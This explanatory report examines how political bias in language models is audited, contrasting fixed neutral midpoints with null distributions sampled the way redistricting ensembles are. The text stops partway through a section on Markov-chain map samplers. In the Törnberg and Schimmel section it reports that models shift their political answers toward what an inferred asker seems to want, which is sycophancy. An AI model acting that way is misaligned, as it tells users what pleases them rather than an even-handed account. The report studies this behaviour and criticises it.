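# Measuring political bias in language models against sampled neutral baselines instead of midpoints

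## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is politically biased if its text leans toward one side of politics. Researchers test for this bias by scoring each answer and comparing the score with a standard of neutrality, usually a single fixed value such as the centre of a questionnaire's scale. People who study electoral maps face a similar problem, and some of them generate thousands of maps under neutral rules and check whether the real map looks unusual among them. It is an open question whether this method also works for language models' answers.

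Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the state should abolish capital punishment. The chatbot gives three arguments for abolition: courts sometimes convict innocent people, death penalty cases cost more than life sentences, and the evidence for deterrence is weak. It gives two against: the worst murderers deserve death, and an executed murderer cannot kill again. Is the answer biased toward abolition?

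Anyone who calls an answer biased is comparing it with something, which is called the baseline. If the baseline is an equal number of arguments for each side, an answer with three arguments for one side and two for the other is biased by one argument, but no answer with five arguments could meet that standard. If one side has more serious arguments, an answer that reports them even-handedly will include more for that side. And if careful writers given the same question and word limit would often produce a three-two split, in either direction, then this particular split is very weak evidence of bias.

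### Why the same question gets different answers

Developers train a language model on a large body of writing to estimate which token, a word or a piece of one, comes next in a text. To produce an answer, the program repeats this task. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, break each round into steps. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the next round starts from the longer text.

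The usual formula, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out, is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the raw score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting known as the temperature. If only two tokens were in play, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a 73% chance at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. A low temperature makes the likeliest token nearly certain, and a high one evens out the odds.

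Each token depends on the ones before it, so one draw can change the rest of the answer. An answer that opens with "Opponents" will continue differently from one that opens with "Supporters". Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of 20 tokens.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which should remove the variation, but in practice some remains. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced it mainly to server load. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can shift the scores slightly, and sometimes a different token then scores highest.

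A single answer is therefore only one random sample of what a model might say. The three-two answer on capital punishment might be two-three if the model were asked again. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which scores models on a political scale from −10 to +10, acknowledges that more repeated answers would help separate this randomness from the effect of the prompt.

### Audits and slant scores

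In this report, an audit is a systematic test of a model's answers for political slant. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, describe the common design, in which researchers ask a model a fixed set of political questions, score the responses and place the result on an ideological scale. The resulting number, called a slant score, places an answer (or a model's answers on average) between two political sides.

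Their own audit gave six models the 62 items of the Political Compass Test, a widely used questionnaire. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), all six scored left of zero, between −1.23 and −0.42. The researchers then repeated the questions with an added sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Five of the six models now scored right of zero, with GPT-5 moving from about −1.07 to +0.47. A slant score therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and is incomplete if reported without the prompt.

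Other audits score free text. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares an answer with a left-wing and a right-wing reference text and rates it from 1 to 5, where 3 means balanced between the two.

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) ran the audit closest to the count of arguments above. They put 28 debate topics to eight models, five times each at six different lengths. A professional debater provided a list of the main arguments on each topic, up to seven a side, and another language model checked which of these each answer asserted. On economic topics, left-wing arguments counted as positive and right-wing ones as negative.

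A model that treated every listed argument alike would score +0.063 on this measure, because the economic topics have 41 arguments on the left and 36 on the right. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan use that value as their baseline instead of zero, which changes the direction of the lean for one model, xAI's Grok 4. In answers with a limit of 200 words or fewer, Grok 4 scored 0.048 below the baseline, a slight lean to the right, but its raw score of about +0.015 would be a slight lean to the left if measured from zero.

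### Midpoints and null distributions

A midpoint, in the broad sense, is any single fixed value used as a baseline, such as zero on a left-right scale, 3 on a five-point scale or +0.063 on a list of arguments. A null distribution is instead the spread of scores we would expect if neutral rules alone produced them.

The difference is easiest to see in an example outside politics. An orchestra has 24 string players and 6 wind players, and its manager picks ten of them for a tour. Eight of the ten are string players, and a wind player suspects favouritism. Compared with a midpoint of five string and five wind players, the group has three string players too many, which suggests the suspicion is right. The null distribution instead shows how often each result would occur if the manager drew names at random. Eight string players is the most likely result, at 37% of draws, because most of the orchestra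 plays strings. Seven or nine comes up in another 49%. A group at the midpoint would be much more unusual, since only 0.9% of random draws contain five string players or fewer.

Drawing from the hat changes the comparison in two ways. It moves the centre from five to eight, which a better-chosen midpoint could also have done. The +0.063 on economic topics is a correction of that sort. The draws also show how much fair results vary around the centre. Six string players and ten are both two away from the typical result, and the null distribution shows how often a fair draw strays that far, which a midpoint alone cannot show.

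The spread has to come from the neutral rule, however, not from the manager's habits. Asking a single model the same question a thousand times shows how much that model's answers vary, but if the model has a steady lean, each answer will look typical among the rest.

### The Monte Carlo p-value

For the orchestra, anyone with a calculator can work out the null distribution exactly. For most things that is impossible, and the substitute is to generate a large sample under the neutral rules, an ensemble, and see where the tested item falls in it. Statisticians know this as a Monte Carlo test. If m is the number of sampled items and b is the number of them at least as extreme as the item under test, then

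p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

Suppose the wind player simulates 999 draws from the hat to test the party of five and five. About nine of them should contain five string players or fewer. If nine do, then m = 999 and b = 9, so p = 10/1,000 = 0.01. Before looking at the result, the tester should decide whether "extreme" means too few string players, too many, or either.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the ones are added. If the manager's party really was drawn from the hat, it is one more draw, making 1,000 in all. Ignoring ties, it is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among the ten most extreme. The more obvious formula, b/m, leaves out the tested item and gives zero whenever no sampled item is as extreme. A p-value of zero would mean that the rule could never produce such a result, which no finite sample can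 establish. With 999 draws, the smallest valid p-value is 0.001.

The correction matters when there are many tests, though it looks trivial for one. Phipson and Smyth imagine a study of 30,000 genes that uses 1,000 random reshufflings for each. The b/m formula would return around 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. Even with the correct formula, an audit of 1,000 answers, all produced under perfectly neutral rules, should turn up about ten with p at or below 0.01.

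People often misread p-values, most commonly by taking p = 0.01 to mean there is a 1% chance that the manager used the hat. The calculation assumes that the manager used the hat, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put this error first in their list of 25 in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also stress that a small p-value is evidence against the whole set of assumptions behind the calculation and does not show which one failed. For example, the manager might dislike string players, or the programme might have included a wind quintet. A large p-value does not rule out bias either, since a biased manager can pick a party that happens to look typical.

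*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, warns that a p-value does not measure how large or important an effect is. This matters for ensembles whenever the neutral spread is narrow, because an item can then lie far into the tail and still differ very little from the typical one. The statement also advises against basing a decision only on whether p passes a threshold.

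### Districts, packing and cracking

An electoral district is an area whose voters elect their own member of a legislature. American states redraw their districts about once a decade, after the census, and in most states the legislature controls the process. Where the lines are drawn can change who wins, even if no one changes their vote. Gerrymandering is drawing the lines to favour a party or group. The US Supreme Court defined its two techniques in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). Cracking divides a party's supporters among several districts so that they fall short of a majority in each. Packing concentrates them in a district that they win by a huge margin, so their surplus votes gain them nothing.

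A small example shows how much district lines can change an election's result. Twenty-five people vote, 15 for party A and 10 for party B, in five districts of five voters each.

| Map | Votes in each district (A–B) | Seats for A | Seats for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's voters cracked | 3–2, 3–2, 3–2, 3–2, 3–2 | 5 | 0 |
| Each party's voters kept together | 5–0, 5–0, 5–0, 0–5, 0–5 | 3 | 2 |
| A's voters packed, the rest cracked | 5–0, 5–0, 2–3, 2–3, 1–4 | 2 | 3 |

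A party with 60% of the vote can win every seat or fall short of a majority, depending on how the districts are drawn. Legislators know this. In 2016, Republican leaders in North Carolina told their mapmaker to produce ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones, and Republicans won ten of the 13 that November.

But a lopsided result does not prove that anyone packed or cracked voters. In *Gerrymandering metrics*, the mathematician Moon Duchin (2018) imagines a state in which every household contains three Republicans and two Democrats. Wherever the lines go, every district is 60% Republican, and Republicans win every seat. Every possible map of that state would fail a test that starts from equal treatment of the parties, including any map drawn by a neutral person. Duchin calls this the baseline problem.

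In Wisconsin in 2012, Republicans won 48.6% of the two-party vote for the State Assembly and took 60 of its 99 seats. A proportional share would have been 48 seats, so by that midpoint the map gave them 12 too many. Gregory Herschlag, Robert Ravier and Jonathan Mattingly used a sampling algorithm to build an ensemble of 19,184 alternative maps that met neutral criteria, meaning rules that ignore which side gains. Duchin reports that with the 2012 votes, these maps gave Republicans between 49 and 61 seats, and most often 55. Democratic voters in Wisconsin live close together in Milwaukee, surrounded by heavily Republican suburbs, so even neutral maps tend to pack them into a few districts. The legislature's map was still an outlier, more extreme than 99.5% of the ensemble. But the most common neutral result was already seven seats above the proportional share, and the legislature's map added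 five more.

### From maps to answers

In the analogy with redistricting, a map corresponds to an answer. The districting rules, such as connected districts of nearly equal population, correspond to rules for an acceptable answer, such as accuracy and a word limit. The seats a map gives one party correspond to the slant score, and the places where voters live correspond to the arguments and evidence available on a topic. An auditor would gather many answers that meet the rules and check whether the model's answer is an outlier among them. On capital punishment, an answer with three arguments for abolition and two against would count as slanted only if few acceptable answers leaned that far toward abolition. This assumes that someone can write down the rules for an acceptable answer, and no statute sets them the way state law sets districting rules.

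## What audits of language models treat as neutral

No law defines an acceptable answer about politics, so everyone who audits a language model for political bias has to choose what counts as neutral. Different auditors use the centre of a questionnaire, equal help for both sides, the middle of a country's party system, or the approval of readers who disagree with each other. A model can look fair by one of these standards and slanted by another.

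### The centre of a questionnaire

Törnberg and Schimmel used the Political Compass Test, which consists of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose among four replies, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with none in the middle. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also uses the test.

In their April 2026 audit, Törnberg and Schimmel scored strong agreement with a political statement as 2, agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and strong disagreement as −2. They reversed the sign wherever agreement is the left-wing reply and then averaged the scores, so a positive average is right-wing. None of these replies scores zero, so a model reaches the centre only if its left-wing and right-wing replies cancel out, which can happen with strong views as well as mild ones.

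Whether zero is neutral also depends on the mix of statements. Törnberg and Schimmel classified all 62 by hand. Agreement counts as right-wing on 36 of them and left-wing on 20, and the other six, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", have no political direction. A respondent with no political views who mildly agreed with every statement would collect 36 points on the right and 20 on the left. Dividing the surplus of 16 by 62 gives a score of about +0.26, which is right of centre.

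People tend to agree with survey statements, and Törnberg and Schimmel report that language models do too. They conclude that the imbalance makes the models' left-wing scores more striking. But the same imbalance would give a respondent who mildly rejected every statement a score of −0.26, more than half the lean of the least left-wing model they tested, Llama 4 Maverick, at −0.42.

The prompt around the statements also matters. Most of the models moved right of zero when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel designed the study mainly to find out why, and they suspected sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They collected 30,990 replies, many of them to opinion-poll questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. When the asker gave no identity, the models' replies to the 500 most divisive questions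 were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% for a conservative Republican asker, but rose only to 85–93% for a progressive Democrat.

One explanation is that the models already assume a left-leaning asker. On 30 of the most divisive questions, Törnberg and Schimmel asked each model which option the asker wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When asked to describe the person behind a bare survey question, the models mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar in 94% of their descriptions. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only six models and a model near the left end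 of a scale has more room to move right whatever the cause.

Törnberg and Schimmel then looked for an asker with no politics. Presenting the asker as a student doing civics homework made almost no difference to the replies. An "ordinary American" and a retiree moved them slightly to the right, by about 0.03 on a measure where the conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. Törnberg and Schimmel could not tell whether those two characters sound a little conservative or the bare question sounds a little progressive, and they acknowledge that they had no fully neutral baseline. Because the wording of any prompt can hint at who is asking, an auditor who uses a questionnaire has to justify both a neutral point on the scale and a neutral prompt.

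### Equal treatment of opposite requests

Paired prompts remove the need for a left-right scale. The auditor sends a model two mirrored requests, such as one for an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay in favour of the Republican alternative. The auditor then compares the replies, taking equal treatment as the neutral point.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test of this kind in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, in forms that range from essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company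 gives its chatbot), and Anthropic warns that differences in setup like this can affect the scores.

Readers might distrust a company's grading of its own product, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

It is harder to decide how similar the two replies must be. Anthropic notes that almost every model would fail if words like "although" had to appear at the same place in both replies, because wording varies even between balanced texts. A test that compared only length would miss loaded language. Anthropic chose a standard between these two. A null distribution, which shows how much the two replies would differ if the model were perfectly fair, would supply a limit on acceptable difference, but Anthropic relies on the grading model's judgement instead.

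Models score much lower under the same idea of neutrality when the grader is stricter. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* uses 50 sets of counterparts, such as socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan, and has each model write for and against each one. A grading model then compares the replies for 38 techniques of slanted writing, including cherry-picked facts and unrepresentative examples, to produce a Sentiment Consistency score. A separate Helpfulness Consistency score rates how useful each reply is, so that a model cannot pass by being equally evasive about everything.

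GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on Sentiment Consistency and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%. When the same researchers ran Anthropic's pairs on these models, the scores were 90% and 91%. Both tests define neutrality as equal treatment, but they differ in which inequalities they count.

Any paired test also assumes that both halves of a pair deserve the same treatment. Obama and Reagan held the same office, but a fair historian need not find equal fault with both. If one of them made more serious mistakes, a model that accurately reported this would lose points.

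### A score of zero that no answer reaches

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores each answer by itself. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that run from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
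- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

It combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The score doesn't show the direction of bias, so a model that favored liberals could get the same score as one that favored conservatives.

Among OpenAI's older models, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models were less objective when answering charged liberal questions than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but it adds that few users ask politically slanted questions.

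OpenAI's staff also wrote reference answers to show what an objective response looks like, and even these did not score zero, so a score such as GPT-4o's 0.107 is hard to interpret. It would be unremarkable if good reference answers typically scored between 0.02 and 0.12, but poor if none scored above 0.03.

### Both sides in thirty words

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six models with a simpler rule, that a balanced answer must include both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model answered political questions in no more than 30 words, and a reporter sorted the answers by hand into left only, right only or both. The newspaper then asked each model every question five times and used another model to sort those answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the results stayed fairly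 stable.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures for each of the six models. Four of them also appear in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, so readers can compare three measures of neutrality on the same models.

| Model | Left-leaning arguments only (Washington Post) | Even-handedness (Anthropic's pairs) | Sentiment Consistency |
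|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% | 40.5% |

GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided model in the newspaper's test, but it did almost as well as Gemini on Anthropic's pairs. Grok 4.3 gave left-only answers half as often as GPT-5.5 but did far worse on the pairs. The different prompts must explain some of this, but the same answer can also score differently under the two standards.

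Suppose a user asks what research supports abolishing the death penalty, and the model describes three studies on wrongful convictions and costs without mentioning the other side. When another user asks what research supports keeping it, the model describes three equally strong studies on deterrence at the same length. The first answer shows no bias under the paired test, because the two answers are even-handed as a pair, but it is slanted under the newspaper's rule because it contains only left-leaning arguments.

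The companies objected to the test. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Schaul that it did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more space for context. OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. The complaint about space is serious. Thirty words make about two sentences, so a model that would give both sides in a full answer may have room for only one. In that case, the test usefully shows which argument the model puts first, but not whether it would leave out the other side in a longer answer.

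The sorting also ignores how much weight an answer gives each side. An answer that mentions an objection to higher taxes on the wealthy and then recommends those taxes would count as "both", just like an answer that takes no position, so a model could always side with the left and still pass every time.

### The centre of a party system

Sweden has eight parties in parliament, so a neutral point cannot be halfway between two parties. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write speeches, essays, social media posts and other texts about 107 political proposals. They did this before the September 2026 election, combining 77 writing tasks with neutral, positive and negative wordings of each proposal, for a total of 148,302 requests. A grading model rated each text from −2 (only arguments against) to +2 (only arguments in favour),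 with 0 for a balanced text.

The researchers averaged each model's scores on each proposal under the neutral wording. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, which averages −0.459. The other five models averaged +0.827. The researchers then compared these averages with the parties' positions on the 97 proposals where every party had a position. Voter guides record these positions as −2, −1, 1 or 2.

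The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were nearest to all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52. But Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, and GPT was almost as close to the Centre Party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models "often end up somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics.

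The distances support the claim that no model clearly favours a party, but they are weaker evidence that the models are in the middle. Because a party's recorded position is never 0, a model that always wrote perfectly balanced texts would be at least 1 point from every party on every proposal, and 2 points away whenever the party completely agreed or disagreed. The party nearest to that model would be the one that took mild positions most often, whatever its politics. GPT comes close to this case, since on 77 of the 107 proposals most of its texts were balanced.

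The wording meant to be neutral was also not always neutral. For example, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" (in English translation) invites a case in favour. This may help explain why no model wrote mostly negative texts on any neutrally worded proposal. Bruinsma and colleagues say the wording and choice of proposals could be responsible. They had not yet finished checking the grading model against human coders.

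Party systems also differ from country to country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar study in the United States, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest this is partly because Swedish politics is further to the left, with higher taxes and more generous welfare. If so, the same text could be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States. Anyone auditing a model used in both countries has to choose one centre or report a separate result for each.

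### What readers see and what they approve of

Another approach treats an answer as neutral if readers, on average, see no lean toward either party. To measure this, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans, who made 180,126 pairwise judgements of slant.

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Democrats saw it less strongly. Readers perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which on average they could not distinguish from neutral. The models from xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, had the second-strongest perceived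 left-leaning slant. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, readers saw less bias and rated the answers higher.

Readers can be wrong, however. Hall told Harrison that the accurate answer may not be the one that looks neutral. A plain statement of fact can seem biased to someone who disputes it.

An answer such as a polite refusal can show no slant and still be useless to everyone. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed a standard, maximum equal approval, that rules out such answers. Under this standard, the same percentage of people on each side would say the ideal answer fairly includes their view, and that percentage would be as high as possible.

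Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a formula. For a given question, let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval of answer y among people on each side, from 0 to 1. First discard every answer that could be improved for one side at no cost to the other. The answers that remain form a set P, known as the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer y* is the member of P with the smallest gap between the sides:

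y* = argmin_{y ∈ P} |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

They tested the idea on 20 issues with 7,434 Americans. The questions came from real posts on Reddit, and each had eight answers. Five were the ordinary responses of five models, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side and one with a short paragraph for both. These are some of the average approval scores:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
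|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary response | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary response | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's ordinary responses and the two-paragraph answers are equally balanced, with a gap of 0.01. But both sides preferred the two-paragraph answers, so only these meet the standard. The two-paragraph answer was the neutral one on 60% of the issues, far more often than any other. GPT-5.4's ordinary responses leaned liberal by 0.12.

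The neutral answer in this experiment was the best of eight candidates, and a ninth might have been better. Approval also varied a lot by topic. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-paragraph answer than for an answer written for their side. Stray and colleagues attribute this to some readers disapproving of including the other side at all.

### Why auditors use midpoints

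All these standards are midpoints in the broad sense. One advantage is that they are simple. A newspaper reader can check whether a 30-word answer contains arguments for both sides, and can follow the verdict without knowing any statistics. Another advantage is that many of them are public. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, which let other researchers run the same test on newer models.

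The midpoint's most important advantage is that it is hard to manipulate. An auditor who commits to equal treatment before seeing any answers cannot move the standard later to protect a favourite model. An ensemble of sampled answers would depend on many more choices, such as who or what writes the answers and which rules they follow, and each choice gives the auditor a chance to steer the result. When nobody can agree on how much weight each side deserves, equal weight is at least predictable to both sides. Stray makes a similar case for equal approval, which he calls "an essential democratic default" when more specific knowledge is lacking.

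A fixed midpoint gives only partial protection, because the auditor still chooses the statements, the pairs and the word limit, which can change a verdict just as much. Developers can also train a model to do well on a public test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports training a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, after which its score on Anthropic's pairs rose from 82% to 98%. The training did not include those pairs, which suggests that the improvement was genuine. A developer who did train on them could get a high score that meant much less.

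### The false-balance objection

The main objection to midpoints is that they reward false balance, or presenting two positions as equally well supported when they are not. The concern predates chatbots. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that, from 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said this kind of neutrality gave fringe opinions equal airtime, and many people believe broadcasters responded to the doctrine by avoiding controversy altogether.

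One question in the Washington Post's test was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini gave arguments on both sides, including that expansion could strengthen the economy, while the other five models gave no argument for conquest. Under the newspaper's rule, only Gemini's answer was balanced. But it is hard to see why a model that declines to argue for wars of conquest should count as left-leaning. The Decoder argues more generally that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so requiring both sides would mean treating facts or basic rights as relative.

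Audits that treat the political midpoint as neutral face a problem close to the baseline problem Duchin described for electoral maps. Where voters live can give one party an advantage even under a neutrally drawn map, and the evidence on a political question can similarly favor one side even when a model answers without bias. Some critics doubt that any standard could work because, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025), true political neutrality is not feasible.

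Defenders of midpoints reply that balance is meant only for disputes about values. Stray and colleagues deliberately left out purely factual questions. For example, they asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be accurate on every topic. Hall told Schaul that most political questions have no known true answer, because people have to add their values to the facts. On such questions, the defenders say, a model that picks a side is imposing its values on the user.

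They can also cite readers' reactions. In the study by Stray and colleagues, participants strongly disliked only 4% of the two-paragraph answers, compared with 7% of ordinary answers and 14% of those written for one side. Complaints about false balance were more common for the two-paragraph answers than for ordinary ones, but still rare. One participant objected that there were "not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers, a topic on which plenty of Americans take each side. Such complaints can come from partisans who don't want to hear from their opponents.

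The reply works for carbon taxes and school vouchers, and it would exclude a question about whether the climate is changing. It works less well for conquest, a question of values on which one side may have very few supporters. Someone has to decide how much support a position needs before a fair answer must include it, and knowing the midpoint doesn't help with that decision.

Many answers also mix values with facts. A good answer on capital punishment covers both whether the state should execute murderers, which is a question of values, and whether executions deter murder, which is a question of evidence. A rule that requires balance only on values doesn't determine how many arguments such an answer should give each side.

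## How an ensemble of neutral electoral maps is sampled

Similarly, a state can require connected districts of equal population, but these rules do not determine how many seats each party should win. Researchers estimate a neutral baseline from an ensemble of maps that obey the rules. The baseline can depend on how the algorithm that generates the maps, called the sampler, picks them, so much of the research concerns the sampler.

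Computers have drawn districts since the 1960s. According to *Recombination* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019), the early programs of Weaver, Hess and Nagel improved a single plan step by step, and Nagel suggested running the same punched cards several times in different random orders. Later researchers instead wanted a range of ordinary maps for comparison. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans* (McCartan and Imai, 2020) credits Cirincione and colleagues (2000) and Chen and Rodden (2013) with methods that build many random maps from scratch, and Mattingly and Vaughn (2014) with an early method that takes a random walk from one map to the next. Expert witnesses began using such samples in American lawsuits in about 2013.

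### A state as a graph

Computers usually store a map as a graph, a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Each node represents a small area, such as a voting precinct, and holds the area's population and its votes in past elections. An edge joins two nodes if their areas share a border. A districting plan is a partition of the graph, which assigns every node to exactly one district. Real district lines rarely cut through a precinct, so this simplification loses little.

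Building the graph requires some judgement. Anderson, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *Census Dual Graphs*, examined graphs of 47 states built from two kinds of census area and found that five of the states had graphs in separate pieces. Hawaii's graph of census tracts has eight pieces, so someone has to decide which islands count as neighbours before any district can include two of them.

### Rules as constraints and weights

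Some rules are hard constraints that every plan in the ensemble must meet. One is contiguity, which means that a person can travel between any two precincts in a district without leaving the district. Another is population balance. If the ideal district has 100,000 people and the tolerance is 5%, each district must have between 95,000 and 105,000.

Other rules are preferences. Most states call for compact districts, but few define the word. One common measure, the Polsby–Popper score, is 4π times a district's area divided by the square of its perimeter. A circle scores 1, a square 0.79 and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide 0.26. On a graph, researchers often instead count cut edges, which are edges whose two ends lie in different districts. Compact plans have short borders, so they have few cut edges.

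A sampler can treat a preference as a weight. The researcher gives each plan ξ a penalty J(ξ), which is higher for less desirable plans, and sets its probability as

π(ξ) ∝ e^(−J(ξ))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Adding 1 to a plan's penalty divides its probability by about 2.7, and an infinite penalty excludes the plan, so the formula also covers hard constraints. The formula defines the target distribution, which gives the probability of each permitted plan. To keep the criteria neutral, researchers leave election results and incumbents' addresses out of the formula. They must still choose the tolerances and penalties, and these choices can affect how a map is judged.

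### Every map of a nine-precinct state

The whole method can be illustrated without sampling by using a very small state. Suppose it has nine precincts of equal population in a 3-by-3 grid, labelled a, b, c in the top row, d, e, f in the middle and g, h, i at the bottom. The law requires three connected districts of three precincts each, and precincts that touch only at a corner do not count as connected. One party has all the votes in the diagonal precincts a, e and i, and its opponent has all the votes in the other six.

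Exactly ten plans meet the rules. One divides the grid into three rows, and another divides it into three columns. The other eight have one straight district along an edge and two L-shaped districts in the remaining space. There are eight of these because the straight district can lie along any of the four edges, and the L shapes then fit together in two ways.

| Plans | Example | Number of plans | Seats for the diagonal party |
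|---|---|---|---|
| Three rows or three columns | abc, def, ghi | 2 | 0 |
| One strip and two L shapes, with the diagonal precincts all in different districts | abc, deg, fhi | 4 | 0 |
| One strip and two L shapes, with two diagonal precincts together | abc, dgh, efi | 4 | 1 |

The diagonal party has a third of the votes, so its proportional share is one of the three seats. But it wins no seats in six of the ten plans. If the legislature adopted one of those six, an auditor who used proportionality as a midpoint would say the map had deprived the party of a seat. The null distribution gives each plan equal weight, so under neutral rules the party wins no seats 60% of the time and one seat the other 40%. Both results are common, so no map of this state could be an outlier in seats.

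The auditor draws the ten plans without using any votes, then adds up the precinct votes in each district to find its winner. The auditor can therefore reuse the plans with votes from a different election.

Larger states have far too many possible districting plans to list, so researchers have to sample them. *Minority Voter Distributions and Partisan Gerrymandering* (2019) counts 4,006 ways to divide a 5-by-5 grid into five equal districts. A 25-by-25 grid with 25 districts has more plans than there are atoms in the universe, according to *Asymptotics of Redistricting the n×n Grid* (2023). *Redistricting Algorithms* (2020) estimates that even Iowa, which builds its four congressional districts from only 99 counties, has about 10^24 possible plans.

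### Building maps from scratch

One simple sampler starts each district at a randomly chosen precinct and adds neighbouring precincts until the districts fill the state. If it cannot finish a map this way, it starts again. Each attempt is independent of the others, so the method can produce a varied collection of maps quickly.

The sampler's weakness is that nobody has worked out how likely it is to produce each plan. If it favours certain shapes, a real map could look unusual because of that bias rather than anything the legislature did. This became a point of dispute in a 2017 lawsuit over Pennsylvania's congressional map. Jowei Chen, a witness for the challengers, compared the map with two sets of 500 plans he had generated with a method based on his work with Rodden. Wendy Tam Cho, a witness for the Republican legislative leaders, objected that the plans did not come from a specified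 target distribution. McCartan and Imai do not judge the witnesses' arguments, but they agree that ensembles without a specified target are hard to interpret.

### Flip chains

A Markov chain is a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. To sample maps with one, researchers start from a valid plan and repeatedly change it at random, collecting the resulting plans. If the chain can reach every plan and does not cycle at fixed intervals, the share of time it spends at each plan approaches a fixed value. These long-run shares are called the stationary distribution. A chain has mixed once the starting plan has almost no influence on the current one.

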